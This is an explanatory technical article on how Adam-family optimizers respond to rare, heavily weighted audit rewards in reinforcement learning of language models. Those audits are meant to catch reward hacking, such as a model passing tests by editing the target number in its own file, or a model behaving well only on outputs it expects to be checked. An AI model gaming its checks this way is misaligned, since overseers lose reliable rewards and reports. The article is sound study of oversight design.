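# Adam and other adaptive optimizers when reward gradients are rare and large

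## Spot-checked rewards and the Adam update

Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For language models the score, called the reward, often comes from an automatic check such as a set of unit tests. An optimizer is the rule that turns those rewards into parameter changes. The most popular optimizer for neural networks, Adam (short for Adaptive Moment Estimation), divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large that parameter's gradients have recently been. This helps when gradients differ a lot in size between parameters, but it can cause trouble when the most informative rewards are rare and very large, as they are when a trainer checks only a few randomly chosen outputs.

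In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models in Countdown-Code, an environment where the model writes one file with an arithmetic expression that should reach a target number and a second file that tests it. A model can pass by changing the target in its own file. A stricter check catches this "hack" by comparing the expression with the original numbers and target. Outside small test environments, the stricter check is often a full test suite or a close reading of the answer, and doing this for every output costs too much, so only a few are checked.

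More data from the cheap check does not show whether the accepted answers are correct. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the complete training record has the same distribution whether all the accepted answers are correct or some of them are hacks, so no monitor that reads only this record can distinguish the two cases. They instead get information about correctness from audits, which are expensive checks of randomly selected model outputs. The audit's verdict becomes the output's reward. Each output is audited with probability q, called the audit rate.

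The idea of training on a random sample of evaluated cases predates both of these papers. The post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* credits a version of it to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who called it counterfactual oversight. Randomness matters because a model that cannot predict which outputs will be audited cannot behave well only on those. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robot locomotion with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. However, they used the feedback to train a reward function, so no single human judgement reached the agent as one very large reward, as it does in the scheme below.

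### The inverse-probability estimator

Suppose the trainer audits each output with probability q, independently of everything else. An audited output with reward r receives r/q, and an unaudited output receives 0. At an audit rate of 1%, an audited reward of 1 becomes 100, and about 99 of every 100 outputs receive 0. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published this weighting for survey sampling in 1952. It lets each sampled case also represent cases that the sample missed.

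The policy gradient is the direction in parameter space that raises the average reward fastest. For one parameter, let s be the derivative of an output's log-probability with respect to that parameter. If every output had an audit, the policy gradient would be the average of r·s. Now let Z equal 1 when an audit takes place and 0 when it does not. The estimator replaces r·s with (Z/q)·r·s, and two lines give its mean and its second moment (the average of its square):

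E[(Z/q)·r·s] = (E[Z]/q)·E[r·s] = E[r·s]

E[((Z/q)·r·s)²] = (E[Z²]/q²)·E[r²·s²] = (1/q)·E[r²·s²]

Both lines rely on the audit being independent of the output. The first also uses E[Z] = q, and the second uses Z² = Z, which holds because Z is either 0 or 1. So the estimator is unbiased (right on average) at any audit rate above zero, and its second moment grows as 1/q. For a given output, the variance is (1 − q)/q times (r·s)². Li and colleagues derive the same factor, (1 − q)/q, for a design that audits whole groups of answers at once. This factor is about 2.6 at the 28% audit rate of their Countdown-Code runs and 99 at a rate of 1%.

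A trainer can audit suspicious outputs more often and keep the reward estimate unbiased by dividing each audited reward by the probability that its output was audited. But an output with no chance of an audit never contributes to the average, so Moya and colleagues require every accepted response to have some chance of an audit when they weight audited cases this way.

The argument also requires that the scaled reward reach the gradient through linear operations only, and common training recipes break this condition before the optimizer runs. Li and colleagues studied group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Subtracting the average is linear, so the expected gradient still equals that of a full audit. But many GRPO implementations then divide by the group's standard deviation, which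 a single huge scaled reward inflates. In an example with eight answers, four of them hacks and four honest failures, the net push on the hacks is +0.468 with no audits and −0.468 when every passing answer is audited. With random audits at a 28% rate, inverse weighting and the division, the average push is +0.016, so training no longer discourages the hacks on average and slightly favors them.

### How heavy the tail is

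Gradient noise is the difference between the estimated gradient and the true one. Optimization theory often assumes that its variance is finite. Heavy-tailed noise is noise for which the theory assumes less, namely that only the p-th moment is bounded, for some tail index p between 1 and 2:

E[|noise|^p] ≤ σ^p

Here σ is the noise scale. When p is below 2, the variance may be infinite. If it is, enormous gradients occur often enough that the average squared gradient never converges.

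Random audits at a fixed rate q do not produce noise of that kind. If r and s are bounded, no gradient can exceed the largest possible |r·s| divided by q, so every moment is finite. For p > 1, however, the bound on the p-th moment grows as q shrinks. For an output with |r·s| = 1, the estimator has size 1/q with probability q, so its p-th moment is q·(1/q)^p, and taking the p-th root gives a scale of q^(−(p−1)/p).

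At q = 1% this is 10 for p = 2 and about 4.6 for p = 1.5. (Subtracting the mean, as the definition of noise strictly requires, changes these to about 9.9 and 4.9.) The largest possible gradient grows by a factor of 100. A convergence theorem can therefore apply to audited training but give a bound too loose to be informative, depending on which of these constants the bound contains. The bound includes the factor of 100 if the theorem assumes a cap on every gradient, but a factor below 5 if it assumes only a bounded 1.5th moment, although the rate under this weaker assumption is usually slower.

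### Audits alone, and audits on top of a proxy

In the pure scheme, audits are the only source of reward, so a step whose batch contains no audit has a gradient of zero unless another training term supplies one. Because the usual gradient is zero, every audit with a nonzero reward causes a spike, which is a gradient much larger than usual.

The mixed scheme keeps a cheap proxy reward on every output and uses audits to correct it. Let c be the proxy reward and r the reward that an audit would assign. The output receives

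c + (Z/q)·(r − c)

which averages to c + (r − c) = r. The proxy's errors cancel in expectation, however bad the proxy is. Its quality affects only the noise, because the variance of the reward is now (1 − q)/q times (r − c)². When audit and proxy agree, the correction is zero and nothing unusual happens.

Li and colleagues used this design in Countdown-Code. A passing answer earned 1.2, the intended reward for a hack was −0.8, and the audit rate was 28%, so a caught hack received 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28, or about −5.9. With the same rewards and a 1% audit rate, a caught hack would have received −198.8.

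In a mixed scheme, the spikes also become rarer as training succeeds, because their frequency depends on the hack rate as well as the audit rate. When those runs began, about a quarter of the answers were hacks, so roughly 7% of outputs (0.28 × 0.254) received large corrections. In the last ten steps the hack rate was below 1%, so fewer than 3 outputs in 1,000 received one, though each correction was as large as before.

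The proxy can also be a learned evaluator instead of a test suite. The Arbital wiki entry *Efficient feedback* proposes training an evaluator to predict costly human ratings and using it to train the main system, with both learning in parallel. This gives a dense signal, but the reward includes the evaluator's mistakes unless something like the audit correction removes them. *TraPO*, a method for language-model reasoning, instead uses a small labelled set to guide training on unlabelled samples, keeping those whose learning trajectories resemble those of the labelled samples.

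In the mixed scheme, the proxy supplies the gradient at steps without an audit. With Adam, the size of this gradient relative to the spikes at audited steps matters a good deal.

### SGD and Adam, line by line

Textbooks write optimizers for a loss to be minimized, so in what follows g is the gradient of the negative reward, θ is one parameter of the model, and α is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) has a single line:

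θ ← θ − α·g

Given the current parameters, the average of this step is −α times the average of g, so if the gradient estimate is unbiased, the average step is proportional to the true gradient. Rare audits make the path more erratic, and the trainer may need a smaller learning rate to keep training stable when a gradient is 100 times the usual size, but the audits do not change the direction of the average step.

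Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, both starting at zero. Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, set out the updates, which at step t run as follows:

1. m ← β1·m + (1 − β1)·g. This is the first moment, a running average of the gradient.
2. v ← β2·v + (1 − β2)·g². This is the second moment, a running average of the squared gradient.
3. m̂ = m/(1 − β1^t) and v̂ = v/(1 − β2^t). This is the bias correction.
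4. θ ← θ − α·m̂/(√v̂ + ε). This is the step.

The decay rates β1 and β2 lie between 0 and 1, and values nearer 1 mean longer memory.

The third line corrects for the zero initialization. With β2 = 0.999, the first squared gradient enters v at a thousandth of its size, and dividing by 1 − 0.999 restores it. The correction still raises v by more than half after 1,000 steps, but by less than 1% after 5,000.

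The constant ε keeps the denominator of Adam's update from getting too close to zero when v is small. It has little effect while √v̂ is much larger than ε. When √v̂ is far smaller than ε, the step becomes roughly α·m̂/ε, which is SGD with momentum at a very high learning rate. A pure scheme with long gaps between audits can reach this point because v shrinks at every step without a gradient.

AdamW, the variant in most of the recent language-model runs discussed here, changes only the treatment of weight decay, a gentle pull of all parameters toward zero. The older method adds the pull to g, and then it passes through m and v like any other gradient. AdamW applies it separately, with a decay coefficient κ:

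θ ← (1 − κ·α)·θ − α·m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

Separating weight decay from the gradient matters slightly when audits are rare. Decay inside g would contribute to the gradient at every step and keep v above zero between audits, whereas AdamW's decay does not enter v. AdamW's decay still shrinks the weights at every step, with or without an audit. This shrinkage was tiny in Li and colleagues' runs on LeetCode programming problems, where a learning rate of 1.75 × 10⁻⁵ and a decay coefficient of 0.1 reduced each weight by less than two parts in a million per step.

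### Published values of β1 and β2

A squared gradient affects v for roughly 1/(1 − β2) steps, which is the memory length. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2018) gives β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999 as the usual recommendation. Language-model developers have often used a different β2. Heilman and Mohanty collected the settings of four well-known models, and Li and colleagues report their own for two reinforcement learning set-ups. All six use β1 = 0.9, which gives the first moment a memory of about 10 steps.

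| Training run | β2 | Memory length (steps) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.999 | 1,000 | Heilman and Mohanty |
| GPT-3 | 0.95 | 20 | Heilman and Mohanty |
| Llama 2 | 0.95 | 20 | Heilman and Mohanty |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.95 | 20 | Heilman and Mohanty |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning on LeetCode | 0.99 | 100 | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning on Countdown-Code | 0.999 | 1,000 | Li and colleagues |

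The spread is fifty-fold, so readers can infer little from "Adam with default settings" about how long a spike stays in the denominator. Values of ε vary even more, from 10⁻⁸ for GPT-3 to 10⁻⁵ for Llama 2.

### Why the average of a ratio goes astray

The first moment is harmless in this respect. It is a weighted sum of gradients, so its average is a weighted average of true gradients from recent steps. A fixed denominator would be harmless too: each parameter would have its own effective learning rate, and each would still move the right way on average. Adam's denominator, however, depends on the same random gradients as its numerator. Leaving out ε and the bias correction, the average normalized step is

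E[m/√v] = E[m]·E[1/√v] + Cov(m, 1/√v)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities move together. An audit spike makes m large and 1/√v small at the same moment. The covariance then has the opposite sign to the spike, and if it is large enough it outweighs the first term.

In the extreme case, β1 and β2 are both zero, so Adam keeps no memory of past gradients and its normalized step is g/|g|, the sign of the current gradient. Suppose that in a mixed scheme the proxy contributes a gradient of −1 at every step, and the audit correction would contribute +2 if applied every time, so the true gradient is +1. If only one step in a hundred is audited and the correction is scaled up by 100 to compensate, the optimizer receives −1 on 99 steps and −1 + 200 = 199 on the other, which still averages +1. SGD therefore moves the parameter down by α per step on average, which is the correct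 direction. Memoryless Adam takes 99 steps of size α up for every one down, so the parameter climbs by an average of 0.98α per step in the wrong direction.

Multiplying every gradient by 100 also multiplies m and √v by 100, so Adam's step stays the same apart from the effect of ε. In the pure scheme, the factor 1/q multiplies every gradient and therefore cancels. Forgetting to scale the audited rewards would produce nearly the same run under Adam, whereas under SGD it would make every step 100 times smaller. In the mixed scheme, the factor multiplies only the correction, not the proxy, so it doesn't cancel, and the average gradient would be wrong without it.

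Li and colleagues remark that their result about equal expected gradients does not carry over to parameter steps under adaptive optimizers or gradient clipping, because those steps are nonlinear in the gradient. Reddi and colleagues had described the practical problem years earlier, in settings unrelated to audits. When Adam and its relatives failed to converge, a few batches typically supplied large, informative gradients, and exponential averaging made their influence die out quickly. A longer memory in v makes the denominator depend less on any single gradient, but it also keeps the denominator high for many steps after a spike.

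## What Adam does with one large gradient

Adam's average step is hard to work out directly because each spike also affects many later steps, so it is easier to start by following one spike through one parameter. Suppose the spike has size G and arrives at step 0, and let k be the number of steps after it. Suppose also that training has run long enough for the bias correction to be close to 1, so the formulas can omit it at first.

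### A spike with no routine gradient

In a pure scheme, if the previous audit was long ago, m and v have both decayed to almost nothing when the spike arrives. The spike enters each average once, and each average then shrinks by its own decay rate at every step:

m(k) = (1 − β1)·β1^k·G

v(k) = (1 − β2)·β2^k·G²

As long as ε is small compared with √v, the length of step k is α·m(k)/√v(k), which is

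α · (1 − β1)/√(1 − β2) · (β1/√β2)^k

G has cancelled. With β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, the first step has length 3.16α, and each later step is about 90% as long as the one before. The steps form a geometric series, so the spike moves the parameter a total distance of

α · (1 − β1)/√(1 − β2) · 1/(1 − β1/√β2)

The total movement is 31.8α for β2 = 0.999 and 5.8α for β2 = 0.95. About 90% of it happens within 22 steps in the first case and 29 in the second. When β2 is very close to 1, the total is roughly α times the square root of the memory length, which is 31.6α for β2 = 0.999, where the memory length is 1,000 steps.

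So Adam moves the parameter equally far whether the trainer scaled the audit by 10 or by 10,000, and a verdict of −0.1 moves it exactly as far as a verdict of −1. The gradient's size cancels separately in every parameter, leaving only its sign. A parameter that barely influenced the audited output therefore moves as far as one that influenced it strongly, unless its gradient is so small that ε matters.

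Kingma and Ba (2014) give the size of the first step in this series, α(1 − β1)/√(1 − β2), in *Adam*, the paper that introduced the optimizer. They call it the largest step at settings like these and say that Adam takes it only when a gradient has been zero at every step except the current one, as happens with a rare audit in a pure scheme. The same figure follows from a bound by Patitucci and Mokhtari (2026), in *Adaptive Optimization via Momentum on Variance-Normalized Gradients*, on Adam's step after a single spike of any size. It is not quite the true maximum, because a run of gradients that grows by about 11% per step can bring the step to 7.3α.

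Their bound requires β1² < β2, or equivalently β1 < √β2, which is also the condition for the series above to shrink. Reddi and colleagues call this condition benign because settings used in practice typically satisfy it. If the condition fails, the spike fades from the denominator faster than from the numerator, and the steps grow. With β1 = 0.99 and β2 = 0.95, each step after the spike would be 1.6% longer than the last, until ε or a new gradient dominated the denominator. Patitucci and Mokhtari saw this in a stress test with such settings, where Adam's largest step grew with the size of the spike.

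### A spike among routine gradients

In a mixed scheme, let the routine gradients from the proxy have typical size s, so that v sits near s² before the spike. After a spike of size G,

v(k) = s²·(1 + A·β2^k), where A = (1 − β2)·(G²/s² − 1)

*AdaShift* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2018) derives the value of v for a large gradient that recurs every d steps, and its formula approaches this one as d grows.

Suppose v is about s² when a gradient G = 100s arrives. With β2 = 0.999, the new squared gradient has a weight of 0.001, so it adds about 10s² to v. This raises v to about 11s² and increases the denominator √v by a factor of 3.3. With β2 = 0.95, the weight is 0.05, so the same gradient adds about 500s² to v and increases the denominator by a factor of 22.

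If the denominator had stayed at s, the spike would have moved the parameter 100α in total, in proportion to its size. Its actual movement is the sum over k of

α · (1 − β1)·β1^k · (G/s)/√(1 + A·β2^k)

which is 30.3α for β2 = 0.999 and 5.8α for β2 = 0.95. These are close to the totals without any routine gradient, because a spike this large supplies most of v by itself. Smaller spikes keep more of their proportion. At G = 10s the spike moves the parameter 9.5α out of 10α with β2 = 0.999, but only about 5α with β2 = 0.95. The changeover comes when G/s is near the square root of the memory length, which is 32 for the longer memory and 4.5 for the shorter one.

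Zhou and colleagues call the total weight a gradient receives over all later steps its net update factor. Here a routine gradient far from any spike has a factor of α/s. The spike is the largest gradient but has the smallest factor, at 30% of α/s with β2 = 0.999 and 6% with β2 = 0.95.

The table collects the results for β1 = 0.9, and adds β2 = 0.99, the value that Li and colleagues used on LeetCode.

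| | β2 = 0.999 | β2 = 0.99 | β2 = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No routine gradient: first step | 3.16α | 1.00α | 0.45α |
| No routine gradient: total movement | 31.8α | 10.5α | 5.8α |
| G = 100s: rise in the denominator | 3.3-fold | 10-fold | 22-fold |
| G = 100s: total movement due to the spike | 30.3α | 10.4α | 5.8α |
| G = 100s: steps until routine steps are within 10% of normal | about 3,750 | about 600 | about 150 |
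| G = 100s: routine progress lost, in ordinary steps | about 1,540 | about 340 | about 96 |

### Why the spike fades from m first

The spike's effect on m fades long before the recovery times in the table have passed. A spike of 100s adds 10s to m when it arrives, but after 44 steps less than 0.1s of that remains. With β2 = 0.999, the denominator takes about 3,750 steps to shrink enough for routine updates to return to 90% of their normal length.

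*SPAM* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the same effect using random gradients with mean 0.1 and variance 0.1, plus one gradient of size 10 inserted at step 30. The first moment took about 50 steps to recover. The second moment had not recovered when the simulation ended at step 200, so the simulation shows only that its recovery takes more than 170 steps.

A large gradient seems to last longer in √v than in m for two reasons. First, v has a longer memory. Second, v squares the gradient, so a gradient 100 times the usual size is 10,000 times the usual size in v, and more of it has to decay before ordinary gradients dominate again. The square root in the denominator does not undo this, because √v shrinks by a factor of √β2 per step while v shrinks by β2, which halves the rate of decay. Even if β1 and β2 were equal, the spike would take twice as long to fade from √v as from m.

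The same paper found that spikes of this size are common even without audits. In pretraining runs of language models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, some gradients were up to 1,000 times the typical size, and setting the spiked gradients to zero improved a 60-million-parameter model. Doing the same to spikes caused by audits would discard the audits' corrections.

The recovery time has a closed form. Routine steps are within 10% of normal once √v is at most s/0.9, and therefore once A·β2^k has fallen to 1/0.81 − 1, or about 0.235. That takes

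k = ln(A/0.235)/(−ln β2)

steps. Because A is inside a logarithm, the size of the spike matters much less here than the memory length. A run that ended 1,000 steps after the spike would still have a denominator 2.2 times its normal size with β2 = 0.999. Two recent papers build lower bounds on Adam's progress from this persistence: Kim (2026), in *Second-Moment Memory in Coordinatewise Adam*, and *Adam under Generalized Smoothness with Second-Moment-Type Stochastic Gradients* (2026).

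### How much routine progress a spike costs

While the denominator is high, every routine step on that parameter is shorter than usual. At step k it has 1/√(1 + A·β2^k) of its normal length, so the share lost is 1 minus that fraction. If R is the initial rise in the denominator, √(1 + A), then replacing the sum of these losses by an integral gives

steps lost ≈ 2/(−ln β2) · ln((1 + R)/2)

The lost progress equals about 1,540 ordinary steps with β2 = 0.999 and R = 3.32, and about 96 with β2 = 0.95 and R = 22.4. The shorter memory slows Adam much more, but the slowdown ends so much sooner that the total lost progress is 16 times smaller.

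These losses are large compared with the movement the spike itself produces, so a large gradient in the right direction can slow the parameter down. Suppose β2 = 0.999 and the routine gradients and the spike all point the same way. The spike moves the parameter 30α forward but then reduces its routine movement by 1,540α, which leaves it about 1,510α behind where it would have been without the audit.

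If the spike opposes the routine gradients, both effects leave the parameter further in the audit's direction, by a total of about 1,570α compared with where it would have been without the spike. Shorter routine steps account for 98% of this difference. A proportional step would have produced a difference of 100α. Whether a series of such spikes moves the parameter in the right direction on average depends on how often they recur.

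Real routine gradients are noisy, and their average is often much smaller than their typical size. If the average is 10% of the typical size, an ordinary step makes only 0.1α of net progress, so the 1,540 lost steps would have made 154α. When the spike points in the same direction as the routine gradients, its push exceeds this lost progress only if the average is below about 2% of the typical size with β2 = 0.999, or about 6% with β2 = 0.95. In either case, the slowdown affects all of the parameter's updates during the recovery, including those from prompts unrelated to the audited one.

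### Scaling every reward, and scaling only the audited ones

A constant factor on every gradient also cancels in the mixed scheme. It scales G and s equally, so their ratio doesn't change and every entry in the table for G = 100s stays the same.

Scaling up only the audited corrections mostly lengthens the slowdown and gives each audit little extra weight. Suppose the trainer cuts the audit rate by a factor of ten and multiplies the corrections by ten to compensate, so that G/s rises from 100 to 1,000. With β2 = 0.999, the spike's movement increases by only about 5%, from 30.3α to 31.8α. The denominator rises 32-fold, recovery takes about 8,350 steps, and the lost movement equals about 5,580 ordinary steps.

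The cancellation requires the factor to be constant over all timesteps, as *Unit Scaling* (2023) specifies. Suppose the trainer changes the reward scale halfway through a run and every gradient becomes ten times larger. With β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, m adjusts to the new scale within a few dozen steps, while v still mostly reflects the old one. If the routine gradients are steady, Adam's steps grow to about 5.2 times their normal length after 17 steps and take thousands more to return to normal. With β2 = 0.95, they are never more than about 11% longer than normal.

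Fernández-Hernández, Pérez-Corral and colleagues derive a general version of this effect in *Why β₁ = β₂ Is Dynamically Special in Adam* (2026). They treat training as a continuous process and find that Adam's step contains a term proportional to the difference between the two memory times multiplied by the gradient's relative growth rate. Rescaling the gradient changes that rate only if the scaling factor varies over time. When v has the longer memory, the term makes steps too long while gradients grow and too short while they shrink. It disappears when β1 = β2. The derivation requires gradients that change smoothly and keep their sign, so it describes a gradual change of scale better than a single spike.

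Many reinforcement learning recipes also add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, and this penalty contributes its own gradient. If the trainer multiplies all rewards by ten but leaves the penalty unchanged, the reward gradient grows relative to the penalty gradient, so the factor of ten no longer cancels in Adam's update.

### Weight decay during the recovery

With AdamW, weight decay stays at full strength during the recovery from a spike, even though the gradient steps are smaller. This is a side effect of the design. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) introduced AdamW in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* to make every weight decay at the same rate, because under the older method weights with large gradients decay less.

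Suppose the routine gradient pushes a weight outward exactly as hard as decay pulls it inward. After the spike with β2 = 0.999, the outward push is 3.3 times weaker and the pull is unchanged, so the weight shrinks until the denominator recovers. Apart from the spike's own push, the weight shrinks by a fraction of about κ·α times the number of ordinary steps lost. With the learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and decay coefficient of 0.1 that Patitucci and Mokhtari used for their GPT-2 runs, 1,540 lost steps would shrink the weight by 1.5%. With the LeetCode settings of Li and colleagues, including their β2 of 0.99, it would shrink by 0.06%, so this effect matters mainly in runs with higher learning rates and higher β2.

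Under the older method, the spike weakens the push and the pull equally, and a balanced weight stays in balance.

The pure scheme has no routine push to weaken, so only weight decay moves a weight during a long gap between audits. If an audit enlarges a weight of size 0.05 by 31.8α, decay with a coefficient of 0.1 removes 0.005α per step and takes about 6,350 steps to undo the change. With β2 = 0.95, the audit moves the weight only 5.8α, and decay takes about 1,170 steps to undo it.

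### Spikes in the first steps

Near the start of training the bias correction is no longer close to 1. Laing and Orvieto (2025), in *Simplifying Adam*, write it as a single factor on the step at step t:

√(1 − β2^t)/(1 − β1^t)

For β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, the bias-correction factor on Adam's learning rate has been described as a gradual warm-up, though *AdamD* (2021) points out that it falls for several steps before it rises. The factor starts at 0.32, reaches its minimum of 0.15 at step 12, and climbs back to 0.31 at step 100 and 0.80 at step 1,000. With β2 = 0.95, it starts at 2.24, drops slightly below 1, and settles at 1 within about 100 steps.

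In a pure scheme, an audit at the first step gives m̂ = G and v̂ = G², so the step has length α for any β1 and β2. With β2 = 0.999, the parameter moves a total of 6.0α over this and later steps, compared with about 25α if the first audit comes at step 1,000 and 31.8α for an audit late in training. With β2 = 0.95, the total is 6.8α for an audit at the first step and 5.8α for one late in training. β2 therefore has little effect on the total movement from an audit at the first step, but changes the movement from a late one more than fivefold.

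In a mixed scheme, an early spike affects the routine steps that follow much more strongly than a late one. After ten steps, v̂ is close to a plain average of ten squared gradients, so a spike at step 1 has a weight of about one tenth. Late in training, with β2 = 0.999, its weight would be one thousandth. For G = 100s, the early spike makes the denominator at step 10 about 32 times its normal size, whereas a late spike raises it at most 3.3-fold. The difference shrinks as more gradients arrive, and the total movement lost is equivalent to about 1,750 ordinary steps, compared with 1,540 for a late spike.

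Laing and Orvieto recommend removing the bias correction. They trained a 160-million-parameter language model with and without it, and the best results were the same when the learning rate followed a warm-up and decay schedule. Those runs used gradient clipping and had no rare, scaled-up rewards, so they do not show how far an early audit would move the parameters. In the pure scheme with β2 = 0.999 and a constant learning rate, removing the correction would increase the movement caused by an audit at the first step from 6.0α to 31.8α.

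## Audit frequency, batch size and the average step

A single spike moves a parameter by an amount that hardly depends on the spike's size. A run with many audits can behave differently, because the denominator already includes the squares of earlier spikes when a new one arrives. The audit rate, the batch size and β2 determine how many earlier audits still contribute to v, and that number largely determines whether the average step points in the right direction.

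### How much an audit shrinks its own step

Take β1 = 0, so that m is simply the current gradient, and let v be the second moment just before an audit with gradient G arrives. The audit changes v to β2·v + (1 − β2)·G², so the step has length

α·G/√(β2·v + (1 − β2)·G²) = [α·G/√(β2·v)] / √(1 + (1 − β2)·G²/(β2·v))

The term in brackets is a step proportional to G. The square root that divides it is the damping, the factor by which the audit's squared gradient shortens its own step.

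In the pure scheme, suppose every audited step brings a gradient of size G and every other step brings zero. A share λ of the steps is audited, so v averages λG², and with this average value the damping becomes

√(1 + (1 − β2)/(β2·λ))

This is close to 1 when λ is much larger than 1 − β2. It is therefore useful to define

N = λ/(1 − β2)

The memory length is 1/(1 − β2) steps and a fraction λ of them contain an audit, so N is the average number of audited steps within v's memory. The damping is √(1 + 1/(β2·N)). It shortens the step by less than 1% when N is 62, but divides it by 1.36 when N is 1.2 and β2 is 0.95. When N is small, the true damping is stronger than this formula gives, because v's average comes mostly from short periods just after audits, and v has usually fallen far below that average by the next audit.

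| Batch size and audit rate | Average audits per batch | λ | N with β2 = 0.95 | N with β2 = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 512, q = 1% | 5.1 | 99.4% | 20 | 994 |
| B = 64, q = 0.1% | 0.064 | 6.2% | 1.2 | 62 |
| B = 64, q = 0.01% | 0.0064 | 0.64% | 0.13 | 6.4 |

When audits are rare, λ is close to q·B, so N is close to q·B/(1 − β2). This is the audit rate times the number of outputs the model produces in one memory length. Doubling either the batch size or the memory length therefore roughly doubles N.

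In a mixed scheme, λ should count only steps with a nonzero correction. By the end of Li and colleagues' runs, fewer than 3 in 1,000 outputs received a large correction. At that rate, with an illustrative batch of 64, at most about 17% of steps would contain a large correction.

### Three regimes

With several audits in every batch, there are hardly any spikes. The batch gradient g is the average of (Z/q)·r·s over B outputs. Writing μ for E[r·s], its mean and second moment are

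E[g] = μ

E[g²] = μ² + (E[r²·s²]/q − μ²)/B

Every step has a gradient, and the reward gradients from different audits partly cancel before Adam squares the gradient. The remaining noise is ordinary minibatch noise, somewhat larger than it would be if every output were audited.

The spikes return when most batches contain no audit. If N is large, however, v contains so many of them that one more makes little difference. In the pure scheme with equal-sized audits, the standard deviation of v is roughly 1/√(2N) of its mean, which is 9% at N = 62 and 28% at N = 6.4. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, use the same idea for ordinary gradient noise: when β2 is close to 1, v stays near its average, and each step is the gradient divided by a near-constant. The average step is then

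α·E[g]/√E[g²] ≈ α·√(q·B)·μ/√E[r²·s²]

Adam's average step has the same sign as μ, so it points in the right direction. Its length is proportional to √(q·B), which is about √λ when audits are rare. Cutting the audit rate by a factor of 100 therefore makes the average step about ten times shorter, whereas SGD's average step would not change.

As audits become rarer, Adam moves the parameters less per step on average but more per audit. If every audit produces the same gradient and a fraction λ of steps has an audit, the average movement per step is α√λ, where α is the learning rate. Dividing by λ gives the movement per audit, α/√λ. At λ = 6.2%, these are about 0.25α per step and 4α per audit.

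Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, prove a bound with the same dependence. They model a gradient that is nonzero with probability p, which corresponds to λ here, and let the memories of m and v grow in proportion to training time. The expected movement between one nonzero gradient and the next is then at most a constant divided by √p. To keep training stable, they propose multiplying the updates by √p, which would reduce the 4α per audit to α. Restoring the speed of a fully audited run would instead require dividing the updates by √λ, so that each audit moved the parameter by 16α. No choice of learning rate can keep both the progress per step and the movement per audit constant as audits become rarer.

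When N is well below 1, the last audit's contribution to v has usually decayed away before the next audit arrives. With β1 = 0, each audit then moves the parameter by about α/√(1 − β2), regardless of the size of its gradient. The average movement per step is λ times that, so it falls in proportion to λ rather than √λ.

Ferbach and colleagues also bound the movement for fixed β1 and β2 with β1² < β2. Whatever the size of the gradients and however small p is, the expected movement between nonzero gradients, in units of α, is at most

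(1 − β1)/(√(1 − β2)·(1 − β1/√β2)²)

With β1 = 0.9 this gives 319α for β2 = 0.999 and 76α for β2 = 0.95. These are about 10 and 13 times the 31.8α and 5.8α of an isolated audit, because the proof allows for leftover movement from audits on all the preceding steps. Ferbach and colleagues take the bound as a reason standard Adam copes reasonably well with sparse gradients. For audits it is also a limitation, because the same cap applies to severe and mild verdicts.

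In the earlier example where memoryless Adam moved the wrong way, the direction of Adam's average movement depends on N. The gradient there is −1 on 99 steps in 100 and +199 on the other. With β2 = 0.95, N is only 0.2. Even 100 steps after an audit, which is the average gap between audits, a proxy step is only about 0.3α long. But the proxy steps between two audits add up to about 30α on average, against about 4α from the audit, so Adam moves about 0.3α per step in the wrong direction. With β2 = 0.999, N is 10, the denominator stays near 20, and Adam moves about 0.05α per step on average in the right direction.

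### Nine small rewards and one large penalty

Suppose a model has a habit that usually earns +1 in an audit but one time in ten causes a serious failure worth −10. The average reward is (9 − 10)/10 = −0.1, so training should make the habit less common. Let every output with the habit push the same parameter with s = 1, so increasing that parameter makes the habit more common.

SGD moves the parameter down on average. With Adam and isolated audits, each verdict moves the parameter the same distance, so nine moves up and one move down leave it eight moves higher. The net change depends on how often the audits approve, not on how bad the failure was.

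The table gives the average movement for the two settings with B = 64, allowing for the random timing of the audits and assuming that β1 = 0 and ε is negligible.

| Audit rate and β2 | N | Movement from a +1 | Movement from a −10 | Net movement per ten audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.01%, β2 = 0.95 | 0.13 | +4.1α | −4.4α | +33α |
| q = 0.1%, β2 = 0.95 | 1.2 | +2.3α | −4.3α | +17α |
| q = 0.01%, β2 = 0.999 | 6.4 | +5.2α | −25α | +21α |
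| q = 0.1%, β2 = 0.999 | 62 | +1.25α | −11.6α | −0.34α |

A reward of +1 is nine times as common as the penalty, so the penalty has to move the parameter more than nine times as far to make the total negative. It moves the parameter only about five times as far at N = 6.4, but 9.3 times as far at N = 62, which is just enough. Using β1 = 0.9 would barely change the two rows with β2 = 0.999, because m decays much faster than v.

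An approximation shows where the sign changes. When N is fairly large, expanding the damping factor gives an average step proportional to

E[r] − E[r³]/(2N·E[r²])

The E[r] term gives the step the trainer wants. The other term is an error that arises because each audit increases the denominator that divides its own gradient, and it shrinks as 1/N. In this example, E[r²] is 10.9 and E[r³] is −99.1, so the error is about +4.5/N, and the step has the right sign only when N is above about 45. At N = 62, the error still cancels almost three quarters of the E[r] term, so the parameter moves down much more slowly than it would with a constant denominator.

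Therefore, no single value of N makes Adam safe. If rewards of +r and −r are equally common, E[r³] is zero and so is the error. Rarer and more severe failures require a larger N. If 99 audits in 100 returned +1 and the other returned −110, the average would be −0.11, about the same as before, but N would have to be close to 500.

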